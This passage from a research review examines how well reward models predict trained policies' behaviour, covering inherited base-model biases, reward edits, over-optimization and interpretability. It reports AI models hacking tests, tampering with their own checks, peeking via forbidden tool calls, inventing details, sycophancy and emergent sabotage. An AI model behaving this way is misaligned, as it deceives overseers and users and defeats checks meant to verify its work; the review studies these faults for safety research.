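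The search is practical because a reward model outputs one number. It scores each token as a finished answer, so the whole vocabulary can be ranked by score. A policy also gives each token a probability, but the token may only be the beginning of a longer answer. When the researchers looked at these probabilities in fine-tuned models, common openings such as "The" and "A" ranked too high for the list to be informative, though they note that a different prompt might have worked better. So the method that produced some of the strongest evidence against narrowness is also evidence that reward models are easier to study. The search does take more computation on a reward model, which needs a separate run for each token, while a language model produces the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a single run.

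The reward models' scores differed greatly, even between two that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The one built from Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and to fragments of computer code in the Llama model.

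These extremes could exaggerate the disagreement, because most tokens are absurd answers to the question and it hardly matters which of two code fragments a reward model scores higher. A second comparison avoids this problem by using the models' scores for about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. Christian and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of items and 0 when they agree on half. It averaged 0.55 between reward models, which means two models agreed on about 78% of pairs. It averaged 0.29 between reward models and people, or about 65% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM.

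These models could disagree even if each followed its own short rule, so disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is complicated. Some of the results even suggest crude rules. Visitors to the site ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that terms for minority groups appear mostly in the unsafe or rejected answers in preference data, so reward models learn to score them lower everywhere. Such a rule would be very simple but harmful, and a rubric fitted to ordinary conversations could easily miss it.

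Other results suggest that the base model influences the scores. Reward models tended to score common words higher, even after the researchers controlled for common words often being more positive. Eight of the ten models showed this effect when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Preference training gives no obvious reason to favour common words, but a base model learns to give them high probability.

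Pairs of reward models with the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, but when the researchers considered both factors together, similarity in RewardBench position explained far more of the similarity in token rankings. The two factors are hard to separate with these ten models because those that share a base model often have similar RewardBench positions. For example, three of the four Gemma models hold the top three positions in the group.

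Movva and colleagues think it is unclear how far the results for one-word answers extend to natural prompts. The 2025 study partly addresses this by searching for longer answers with high and low scores. These showed similar patterns, but the prompts were still about the best or worst thing ever. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) provides more relevant evidence because it uses questions about social, economic and political opinions. Agreement with people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On one dataset, the measure of agreement with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. This confirms that reward models are not interchangeable, but these models differed in more than their base models, so the results don't show what caused the differences.

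### Leanings that survive reward training

In a second study, which appeared in January 2026, Christian and largely the same colleagues tested whether the base model is responsible. They again used ten leading reward models, four from Gemma and six from Llama, but replaced the single prompt with 54 variations, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of human values, rather than picking out striking words by eye. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friends".

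When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal rules out the possibility that each family simply gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

The differences between the two families' average ranks were about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other family about 61% of the time. This is a moderate tendency, and the two families overlap a lot. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based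 models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The team also tested five moral values from another dictionary. With positive prompts, the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words for authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words for care, loyalty and sanctity. With negative prompts, these differences should have reversed, but only the one for care did. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how the models score the words themselves rather than the values being tested.

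If these leanings come from the base models, they should be present before any reward training. To test this, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to the same kinds of words. They found the same split in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those trained only to predict text.

They also compared the two language models across the whole of their shared vocabulary. The formula for the ideal policy can be run backwards: given two language models, one can work out which reward would turn the first into the second. With β = 1, and leaving out a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward for a token is

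r = log(q / p)

where p is its probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. This has a practical problem. Suppose a junk token has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama. Its reward is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. A word that rises from 20% to 50% gets only 0.92. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by the token's average probability in the two models:

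score = ½(p + q) · log(q / p)

The junk token now gets almost zero and the ordinary word gets 0.32. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest out of more than 85,000 tokens. A formatting mark scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models below 405 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

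This result slightly weakens the case that reward models are easier to study, because token probabilities can reveal the same contrast as reward scores, as long as researchers weight the probabilities suitably or compare only a chosen set of nouns.

The evidence so far is a resemblance between base models and reward models that other people had trained, often on different data. The best evidence of a causal link comes from reward models that the team trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with three billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion, and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. One run used about 77,000 pairs collected by Skywork, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The team saved the models every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on each copy.

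In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled after about a third of the training, but a clear gap remained.

More data helped, and its source made little difference. The gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A commercial developer could plausibly have that many, since Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings that contain well over 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues caution that they tested only two dimensions of value, and that reducing many inherited leanings at once may take more data.

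Two further comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs are not always enough. Reward models the team trained from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. In the Skywork run, the gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow, even with the largest dataset. The team also examined two reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and the gap between them was still striking. But those models were trained with a method that keeps the base model's original output layer and is designed to preserve its ability to write text, which may be why the base models' leanings survived. The training method could therefore matter as much as the amount of data.

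The training method may also have preserved some of the gap. To save computation, the team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove the leanings with fewer pairs.

The inherited leaning is easy to state: "this model favours freedom over love". But nobody could have discovered it from the preference data, and nobody knows how many more such leanings there are. The researchers found this one because they looked for it with a suitable word list. A full account of a reward model might have to read "whatever the base model favours, with these corrections", which is a short description only for someone who already understands the base model.

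This also suggests how both groups of studies could be right. Movva and colleagues point out that if the two answers in every pair are alike in some respect, the data cannot reveal any preference about it. Pairs in which one answer is better only because it values freedom over love must be rare in ordinary conversations. A reward model has thousands of relevant comparisons to learn from on length, formatting or refusing, and a short list of features predicts its scores there fairly well. Where relevant comparisons are scarce, it relies mostly on what it inherited from the base model. A rubric tested on ordinary pairs could then score well without mentioning the inherited leanings.

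Some persistent faults don't depend on the choice of base model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares five reward models, three of which share a training pipeline but have different base models, and finds that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist. Faults that appear across all the base models are good candidates for a short general list, but those inherited from a particular base model require a separate check for each one.

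The controlled runs don't show whether preference training has trouble removing inherited leanings or had too few relevant pairs. Researchers could add a few thousand pairs whose answers differ mainly in whether they stress independence or relationships, with the same preferred answers for both base models. If the gap then closed quickly, developers could fix each leaning once they found it, and the main problem would be finding them all. If the gap remained, the reward model would have kept part of its base model's values despite clear training data to the contrary.

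## Whether knowing the reward tells you what the policy will do

A policy can depart from its reward model because the base model still influences it, training gives it only a score, several goals earn the same reward, or it produces text that the reward model scores wrongly. To find out how much this matters, researchers can change a reward model in a known way, train a policy on it, and check whether the policy changes as they expected. In spring 2026, Sodhi and colleagues and Nadaf both described this experiment as still open. Sodhi and colleagues wanted to know whether rewriting a criterion in a rubric would change the intended behaviour without causing new faults. Nadaf asked whether removing a preference from the reward head would also remove it from the policy. Several teams ran versions of the test that year.

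### Forecasts made before training

The most careful study is *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team made eight copies of a small reward model, each edited to raise or lower the reward for one or more of four features of an answer: headers and bold type, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of outside resources. To raise the reward for headers, for example, they deleted the headers from some answers and trained the copy to prefer the versions with headers by a larger margin. For comparison, they trained a ninth copy on the same pairs with the original margins. They then trained each of six policies for 200 more steps against each of the nine copies separately, for a total of 54 runs.

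The team fixed its forecasts before the runs. In a small training step, a feature becomes more common if the answers that have more of it score higher than the policy's other answers to the same prompt. An edit should therefore change a feature in proportion to a covariance:

change in feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt, then averaged over many prompts, and κ is a constant that depends on how long training lasts. Suppose a policy's four answers to a prompt contain 0, 0, 4 and 4 headers, and the edited reward model scores only the last two differently, each one point higher than before. Multiplying each answer's header count by its score change gives an average of 2. The average header count times the average score change is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the covariance is 2 − 1 = 1. The formula therefore predicts more headers,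 and also longer answers if the last two are the longest.

Two edits made answers so long that many hit the length limit, so the team excluded them under a rule it had set in advance. For the other six edits, 20 of the 24 forecasts had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 were right. With κ fitted to the results, the formula accounted for 82% of the squared changes in headers, list markers and length. In a stricter test, the team kept those values of κ but replaced the edited copies with three better reward models. The forecasts were correct for all seven clear directions and accounted for 66% of the changes.

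This is good evidence that the reward can show where training leads, but getting it didn't require interpreting the reward model, because the formula needs only scores and a sample of the current policy's answers. The team also tried something closer to what interpretability offers, a list of how much each feature changes each reward model's score. They measured these effects by deleting a feature from an answer and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Forecasts from the list accounted for only 50% of the changes overall and 7% of the changes in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. The team's explanation is that a reward model that favors headers more strongly also tends to give higher scores to long answers with headers, and no item on the list covers that. An accurate list of preferences can therefore still miss a large effect that nobody thought to include.

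The changes were also much smaller than the formula for the ideal policy implies. With the penalty the team used, κ should have been 200, but the fitted values were between 41 and 49. In longer runs, they cut the penalty to a quarter, which should have quadrupled the final change in formatting, but the change less than doubled.

Nadaf's version of the test starts from the reward head, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, came close to running it. They trained a network similar to an SAE, with features tied in advance to attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute they found the direction C along which the reward model's final state h varies with it, and took some of that direction out of the reward direction w:

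w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. Liu and colleagues combined several such edits in a seven-billion-parameter reward model and trained two policies on it. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the policies' answers.

| Policy | Stage | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
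| | Original reward model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited reward model | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original reward model | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited reward model | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edits carried over to both policies, whose answers were judged about as good as before or better. Since the reward model had several edits at once, the table can't show which edit caused which improvement. When Liu and colleagues edited the reward head along each feature's own direction instead of C, accuracy on three benchmarks of reward-model bias rose by only about half a point, compared with 6 to 16 points using C, so finding a feature with the right label was not enough to remove the preference.

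Edits to the reward can also overshoot. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the uncorrected reward favoured short answers, and the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. With three increasingly strong corrections, their length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. Changes to a judge's rubric can carry over to the policy too. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), one policy was trained on the preferences of a judge whose rubric favoured short responses, and it gave one-token answers even where a brief explanation would have been better.

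### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show that this accuracy predicts little about the resulting policy. They trained one reward model from Qwen and one from Llama on pairs from the same collection, giving the Qwen model fewer pairs so that both reached 79.8% accuracy. They used each reward model to train policies from both families, then asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about roughly 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things.

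| Policy | Reward model | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Policies trained on the Qwen reward model made things up, and those trained on the Llama reward model mostly explained how to look up the answer.

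The scores predicted part of this. Before any reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model already scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above honest uncertainty. But the Llama reward model scored the two about equally on the untrained Qwen policy's answers, and it scored deflecting higher only on answers from policies that had trained on it. Someone who checked it beforehand would have expected the Qwen policy to keep inventing details about as often, but the rate fell from 83% to 17%.

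The reward models were a better guide to sycophancy. Neither model's scores depended much on whether an answer repeated a user's wrong suggestion, and after training the policies followed such suggestions about as often as before. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that training pushes policies toward faults that raise the reward and leaves in place faults that don't affect it.

### Where the goblins came from

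After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

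The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced them to "Nerdy", a personality setting that ChatGPT users could choose. Its prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

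This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses. But OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and creature words were also spreading in responses without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, though from a much lower starting point.

OpenAI suggests two reasons. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably confine a habit to the prompts on which it earned reward. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, which can strengthen a rewarded habit further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

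In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The reward signal therefore explained where the habit came from but not why it spread. Someone who knew beforehand that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words could have predicted goblins in the 2.5% of responses that used the Nerdy personality. To predict them elsewhere, they would also have needed to know how training on one prompt affects behaviour on others, and which outputs OpenAI would reuse.

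Investigators looked at the reward signal only after people had noticed the policy's behaviour, so they knew which words to compare. A method like that of Movva and colleagues, which lists preferences without starting from a suspected one, might have found the preference for creature metaphors earlier. But someone would still have had to recognise that a preference for goblins was a problem when it was listed among other harmless-looking preferences.

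### Rising scores without rising quality

The longer a policy trains on an imperfect reward model, the less reliably the reward model's score measures the policy's quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem, called over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

Wang, Du and colleagues measured the effect again in October 2026, using the average of two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in score was not matched by a gain in quality. In one run, quality peaked at step 370 of 600, then stayed nearly flat while the score kept rising. The team attributes the lack of a larger drop to the penalty for moving away from the base model.

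The team then tried to explain the excess score by removing one habit at a time from the finished policies' answers. When both the policy and the reward model came from Qwen, formatting accounted for 35% of the excess. Under the Llama reward model, it accounted for at most 4%. Together, length and the eight habits they tested explained at most half of the excess in any combination of models, even though the team could study the finished policies' answers.

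The formatting exploit would also have been hard to find in advance. When the team picked the highest-scoring of 256 answers from the starting policy, formatting contributed nothing to the excess. Formatting mattered only late in training, once the policy had learned to write answers that the starting policy hardly ever produced.

Some exploits are much easier to foresee. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward that checked only the format of answers about charts rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) introduced four kinds of weakness into an exact checker and trained policies on the weakened versions. One version tested only whether the features cited in an explanation were sufficient for the decision, and a policy trained on it cited eight features when three were enough. But one of the four kinds of weakness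 did no harm, so a known gap in a reward doesn't always lead to a fault in the policy.

Over-optimization also limited Wang, Zhang and colleagues' forecasts. Besides features such as headers, they forecast how each edit would change the excess of score over quality. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits matched the actual one almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits forecast to be best tended to be the worst. Rankings of the three replacement reward models did not reverse. The reversal seems to depend on how much a policy changes. After edits that lowered the credit for headers, policies eventually changed two to three times as much as forecast.

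Part of the reason may be that the same reward can change a policy's behavior in different directions depending on how strongly it is optimized. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the exact condition under which ideal training makes sycophantic answers more common. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β·r), where r is the reward and β is the optimization strength, so sycophantic answers become more common if exp(β·r) is higher on average for them than for other answers. This is nearly the same as comparing average rewards when β is small, but the highest rewards dominate as β grows.

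Suppose half of a base model's answers are sycophantic and score 0 or 2 equally often, while the honest answers all score 1.2. The reward model then prefers honest answers on average, by 1.2 to 1. With β = 0.1, the share of sycophantic answers falls slightly, to 49.6%, but it rises to 56% with β = 1 and to 85% with β = 3. A researcher who expected less sycophancy because the reward model prefers honesty on average would be wrong about two of these three policies.

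### An edit that moved the problem

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, made an edit that needs no interpretation. They trained a Llama policy with three billion parameters on a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new score = r − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Policies trained without the penalty kept the base model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the higher confidence and lower accuracy.

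One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models also tend to score more confident answers higher. The formula has no term for confidence, so someone who knew exactly how the reward had been edited, but not how the policy tended to behave, could easily have missed this effect.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They construct four cases with the same reward model, edit, true reward and test data, but different base models. Under ideal training, the edit succeeds cleanly in the first case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, shifts the problem without improving quality in the third, and lowers quality in the fourth. No test that uses only the shared data can distinguish these cases, even if the tester knows the true reward. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases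 and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also doesn't rule out tests that use the policy's own answers, as the covariance forecasts do. If the starting policy's shorter answers already tended to be more confident, a length penalty would raise confidence from the first steps. A forecast could reveal this before training, but only if someone thought to track confidence.

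### Old rewards and new policies

If a reward model captures a task, a new policy should be able to learn the task from it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in simple simulated worlds. They trained an agent and a reward model together, giving the reward model new comparisons of the agent's behaviour as the agent improved. They then froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and measured the new agent's true reward.

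In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the researchers gave some of the first agents more practice between rounds of comparisons. These agents ran better, but the new agents trained on their reward models ran worse. The number of comparisons was the same, but with more practice, almost all of them were between good runs. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned too little about bad runs to guide an untrained agent.

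Another world was a grid with two rooms and a doorway, where agents earned reward for staying in the inner room. Some new agents did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The first agents had mostly stayed in the inner room, so the reward model was trained on little data from the outer one and sometimes gave it high scores by accident. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, these accidental high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the first one. Averaging made little difference to the first agents.

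In the grid, the researchers calculated the new agents' policies directly from the learned reward, with no trial and error. Someone who had read the entire reward function could therefore have predicted the new agents' behaviour, including their failures, but could have been wrong about the first agent, which did well because it seldom went where the scores were faulty. How well someone can predict a policy from a reward model can therefore depend on what the policy has explored.

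McKinney and colleagues caution that their worlds were simple and that failures in harder tasks may have other causes. Language-model policies also start from a capable base model and are usually penalized for moving away from it, which should make such failures less severe. But the problem also occurred in three of the Atari games in Ibarz and colleagues' *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), where agents with a frozen reward model did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning.

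In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a faulty hand-written reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, lower the reward where it was too high, and repeat. They point out that correcting the reward for only a few steps may be enough to turn a very poor policy into a nearly ideal one. A reward can therefore be almost entirely right and still produce bad behaviour, and this method finds the error from the trained policy's behaviour.

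### Correct rewards and bad habits

Even a reward without errors can produce a policy that cheats. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) used coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and 28% of its solutions were hacks. They then kept only honest solutions, 146 in total, and inspected many of them by hand.

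Next they fine-tuned the same model on these honest solutions but left out the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before the fine-tuning, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the instruction left in. When the researchers left the instruction in and trained on honest solutions, hacking went down.

The solutions included the model's reasoning, which probably explains the result. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. The instruction was absent, so the model was learning to think about passing tests without being asked to.

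Alex Turner, who mentored the project, thinks this supports his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A reader objected that training strengthens whatever most easily produces the rewarded text, which may not be the computation that originally produced it. Other readers suggested repeating the experiment with the reasoning removed to see how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

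The effect also depended on the starting model. When the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. But in every model, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

The experiment used one coding task, a small dataset, and fine-tuning on selected answers rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers say the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. But *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a related reinforcement-learning experiment in which the policy could use forbidden tool calls to peek at information in Countdown, a number puzzle. Removing every attempt that did so from training did not reliably stop the policy from cheating.

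Cheating also spread between tasks in that study. The base model peeked in 30% of chess episodes and solved 26% honestly. After training on Countdown alone, it peeked in 99% of chess episodes and solved 1% honestly. Training on chess likewise increased cheating in Countdown. Someone who examined the Countdown reward could have found the loophole and predicted cheating on Countdown, but that reward contains no information about chess.

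In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including sabotage. Lamparth and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that safety training can work on prompts like those used in the training while misalignment persists in agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps.

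Inspired by MacDiarmid and colleagues, Nadaf looked for such links in the reward model itself, using a detector in reward-lens that checks whether the model's preferences about sabotage, deception and four other kinds of misbehaviour rise and fall together. The result can't yet support a prediction, because the detector used only one to three examples of each kind, and correlations between two or three numbers are often close to 1 or −1 by chance. More examples might not be enough, because this kind of spread depends on what the policy associates with cheating, and a reward model that scores only coding answers may not contain those associations.

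### One reward, different prompts

In the perfect-labels experiment, leaving out an instruction made hacking worse. Inoculation prompting uses the same mechanism to reduce hacking. Developers keep the reward the same but add a prompt during training that permits or invites the bad behaviour, then remove the prompt before deployment.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on a version of Countdown in which a program could cheat by tampering with its own test. During training only, the prompt included a sentence saying that the test would pass if the model did "this" without errors. Both models cheated almost every time when the prompt included that sentence and almost never when it didn't. Anyone who predicted the deployed models' behaviour from the reward would have expected constant cheating.

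*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains this as a change in what triggers the behaviour. If the prompt already calls for cheating, the model can learn to cheat when a prompt calls for it, rather than in general. The flawed part of the reward then stops affecting its behaviour on ordinary prompts. Azarbal, who ran the perfect-labels experiment, helped develop a related method called recontextualization. It generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers paired with a more permissive prompt, so that the model learns to behave well even when the prompt would allow misbehaviour.

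According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe inoculation as part of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper's survey of earlier work adds that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Sentences that resemble the inoculation prompt can also trigger misalignment later, even when they mean the opposite. Part of the benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt.

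The goblin case shows that this separation can fail. OpenAI also rewarded a behaviour only under a particular prompt, but the behaviour spread to responses without that prompt. One difference is that an inoculation prompt gives the model a reason for the behaviour, while the Nerdy prompt included an instruction to be playful and, in the part OpenAI published, no mention of creatures. Another is that OpenAI reused the model's outputs in later training. Either could explain why the goblins spread and the cheating in *Countdown-Code* mostly didn't. To test which explanation is right, researchers could repeat the Nerdy training with an explicit instruction to mention goblins, without reusing any of the outputs.

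## How far policies can be interpreted directly

A reward model doesn't determine much of a policy's behaviour, so researchers also study policies directly. How well this works matters here because reward models only have to be easier to interpret than policies. Researchers can identify some of a policy's traits with little effort, but tracing parts of its computation takes much more. Several teams have also planted a fault in a policy and checked whether investigators could find it, which measures fairly directly how useful interpretation is for safety.

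### Reading a trait from a direction

A persona vector is a direction in a policy's internal state that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that adding or subtracting such a vector can control sycophancy. In a review of mechanistic interpretability from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual recipe for vectors of this kind. A researcher writes pairs of texts, one showing the trait and the other its opposite, and runs both through the policy. The vector is the average difference between the residual streams h at the last token, taken at some chosen layer:

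v = average h for the trait − average h for its opposite

On new text, v·h measures how strongly the trait is present. Adding a multiple of v to h while the policy generates text strengthens or weakens the trait.

The number v·h has the same form as a reward model's w·h, so a persona vector gives researchers something like a reward direction inside a policy, for one trait at a time. Researchers can estimate v from some contrasting texts, which narrows the gap in effort between interpreting policies and interpreting reward models. Some gap remains because w doesn't have to be estimated.

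Some traits are much easier to read this way than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared how strongly a system prompt called for a trait with the vector's score. The relationship explained 73% to 90% of the variation for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. Sycophancy and hallucination are among the faults people most want to detect. The prompts also asked for the trait openly, so even a high figure doesn't show that the vector would reveal a trait nobody had asked for.

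If steering along several different directions can suppress a behaviour, success with one of them is weak evidence that the policy itself uses that direction to produce the behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a steering vector made specifically for sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. Selected role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the specific vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. The vectors may still act on the same mechanism further along in the model.

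A label such as "sycophantic" can also cover several behaviours. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed persona vectors as a language model learned to predict text. The vectors changed most early on but never fully stabilised. The behaviour changed with them, and indirect sycophancy steadily declined. Traits like these exist before a reward model scores any outputs, so a researcher who finds one in a policy may not find its cause in the reward.

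Barez and colleagues add that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the ones used to make them, and that these failures produce no error message. For example, a vector that suppresses toxic language on a benchmark may fail to suppress new toxic slang.

### Tracing a computation

Circuit tracing is much more ambitious, since it tries to show how a policy arrives at a particular token. It starts by training transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use their list of features to imitate what an MLP does to its input. Researchers put transcoders in place of the MLPs, run a prompt through the network, and draw a graph of the features that become active. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the weight of the link from a node s to a later node t as

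A = (activity of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. A program deletes links with weights close to zero, and experts work out a circuit from what is left. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the circuit might run from "Eiffel" and "Tower" to a feature for Paris, then to the token "Paris".

Transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph also needs error nodes for whatever the features miss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much these errors matter in two ways, comparing four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. With the best design, about 90% of the influence arriving at a typical node came from nodes with a known role, but about 62% of the influence running from the prompt to the output passed only through such nodes. The second figure is lower because the losses compound along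 a path. If 90% survives each step, 59% is left after five.

Over a third of the influence therefore passes through at least one unexplained node in the graph. A researcher could trace a reward model in the same way by ending the graph at the score instead of at a token. But the errors come from the transcoders in the layers below that endpoint, so there is no obvious reason to expect much better figures.

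Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues cite a figure of thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and consider it infeasible for the largest models for now. Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, sometimes more than 256, and run only a few of them on each token. Patching one layer can then change which MLPs run in later layers, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in the output. A reward model built from one of these models would have the same problem.

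Even very thorough explanations may need revising. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the algorithm that networks learn when trained on group operations, a single well-defined task from abstract algebra. A second team showed that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team found gaps in both.

These problems don't show that policies are especially hard to explain, because the errors, resource demands and competing explanations all arise in the body of the network, which a policy and a reward model have in common. According to the review, researchers often assume that understanding a model's workings makes it safer, but they have largely not tested this assumption. Audits are one way to test it.

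### A policy with a hidden objective

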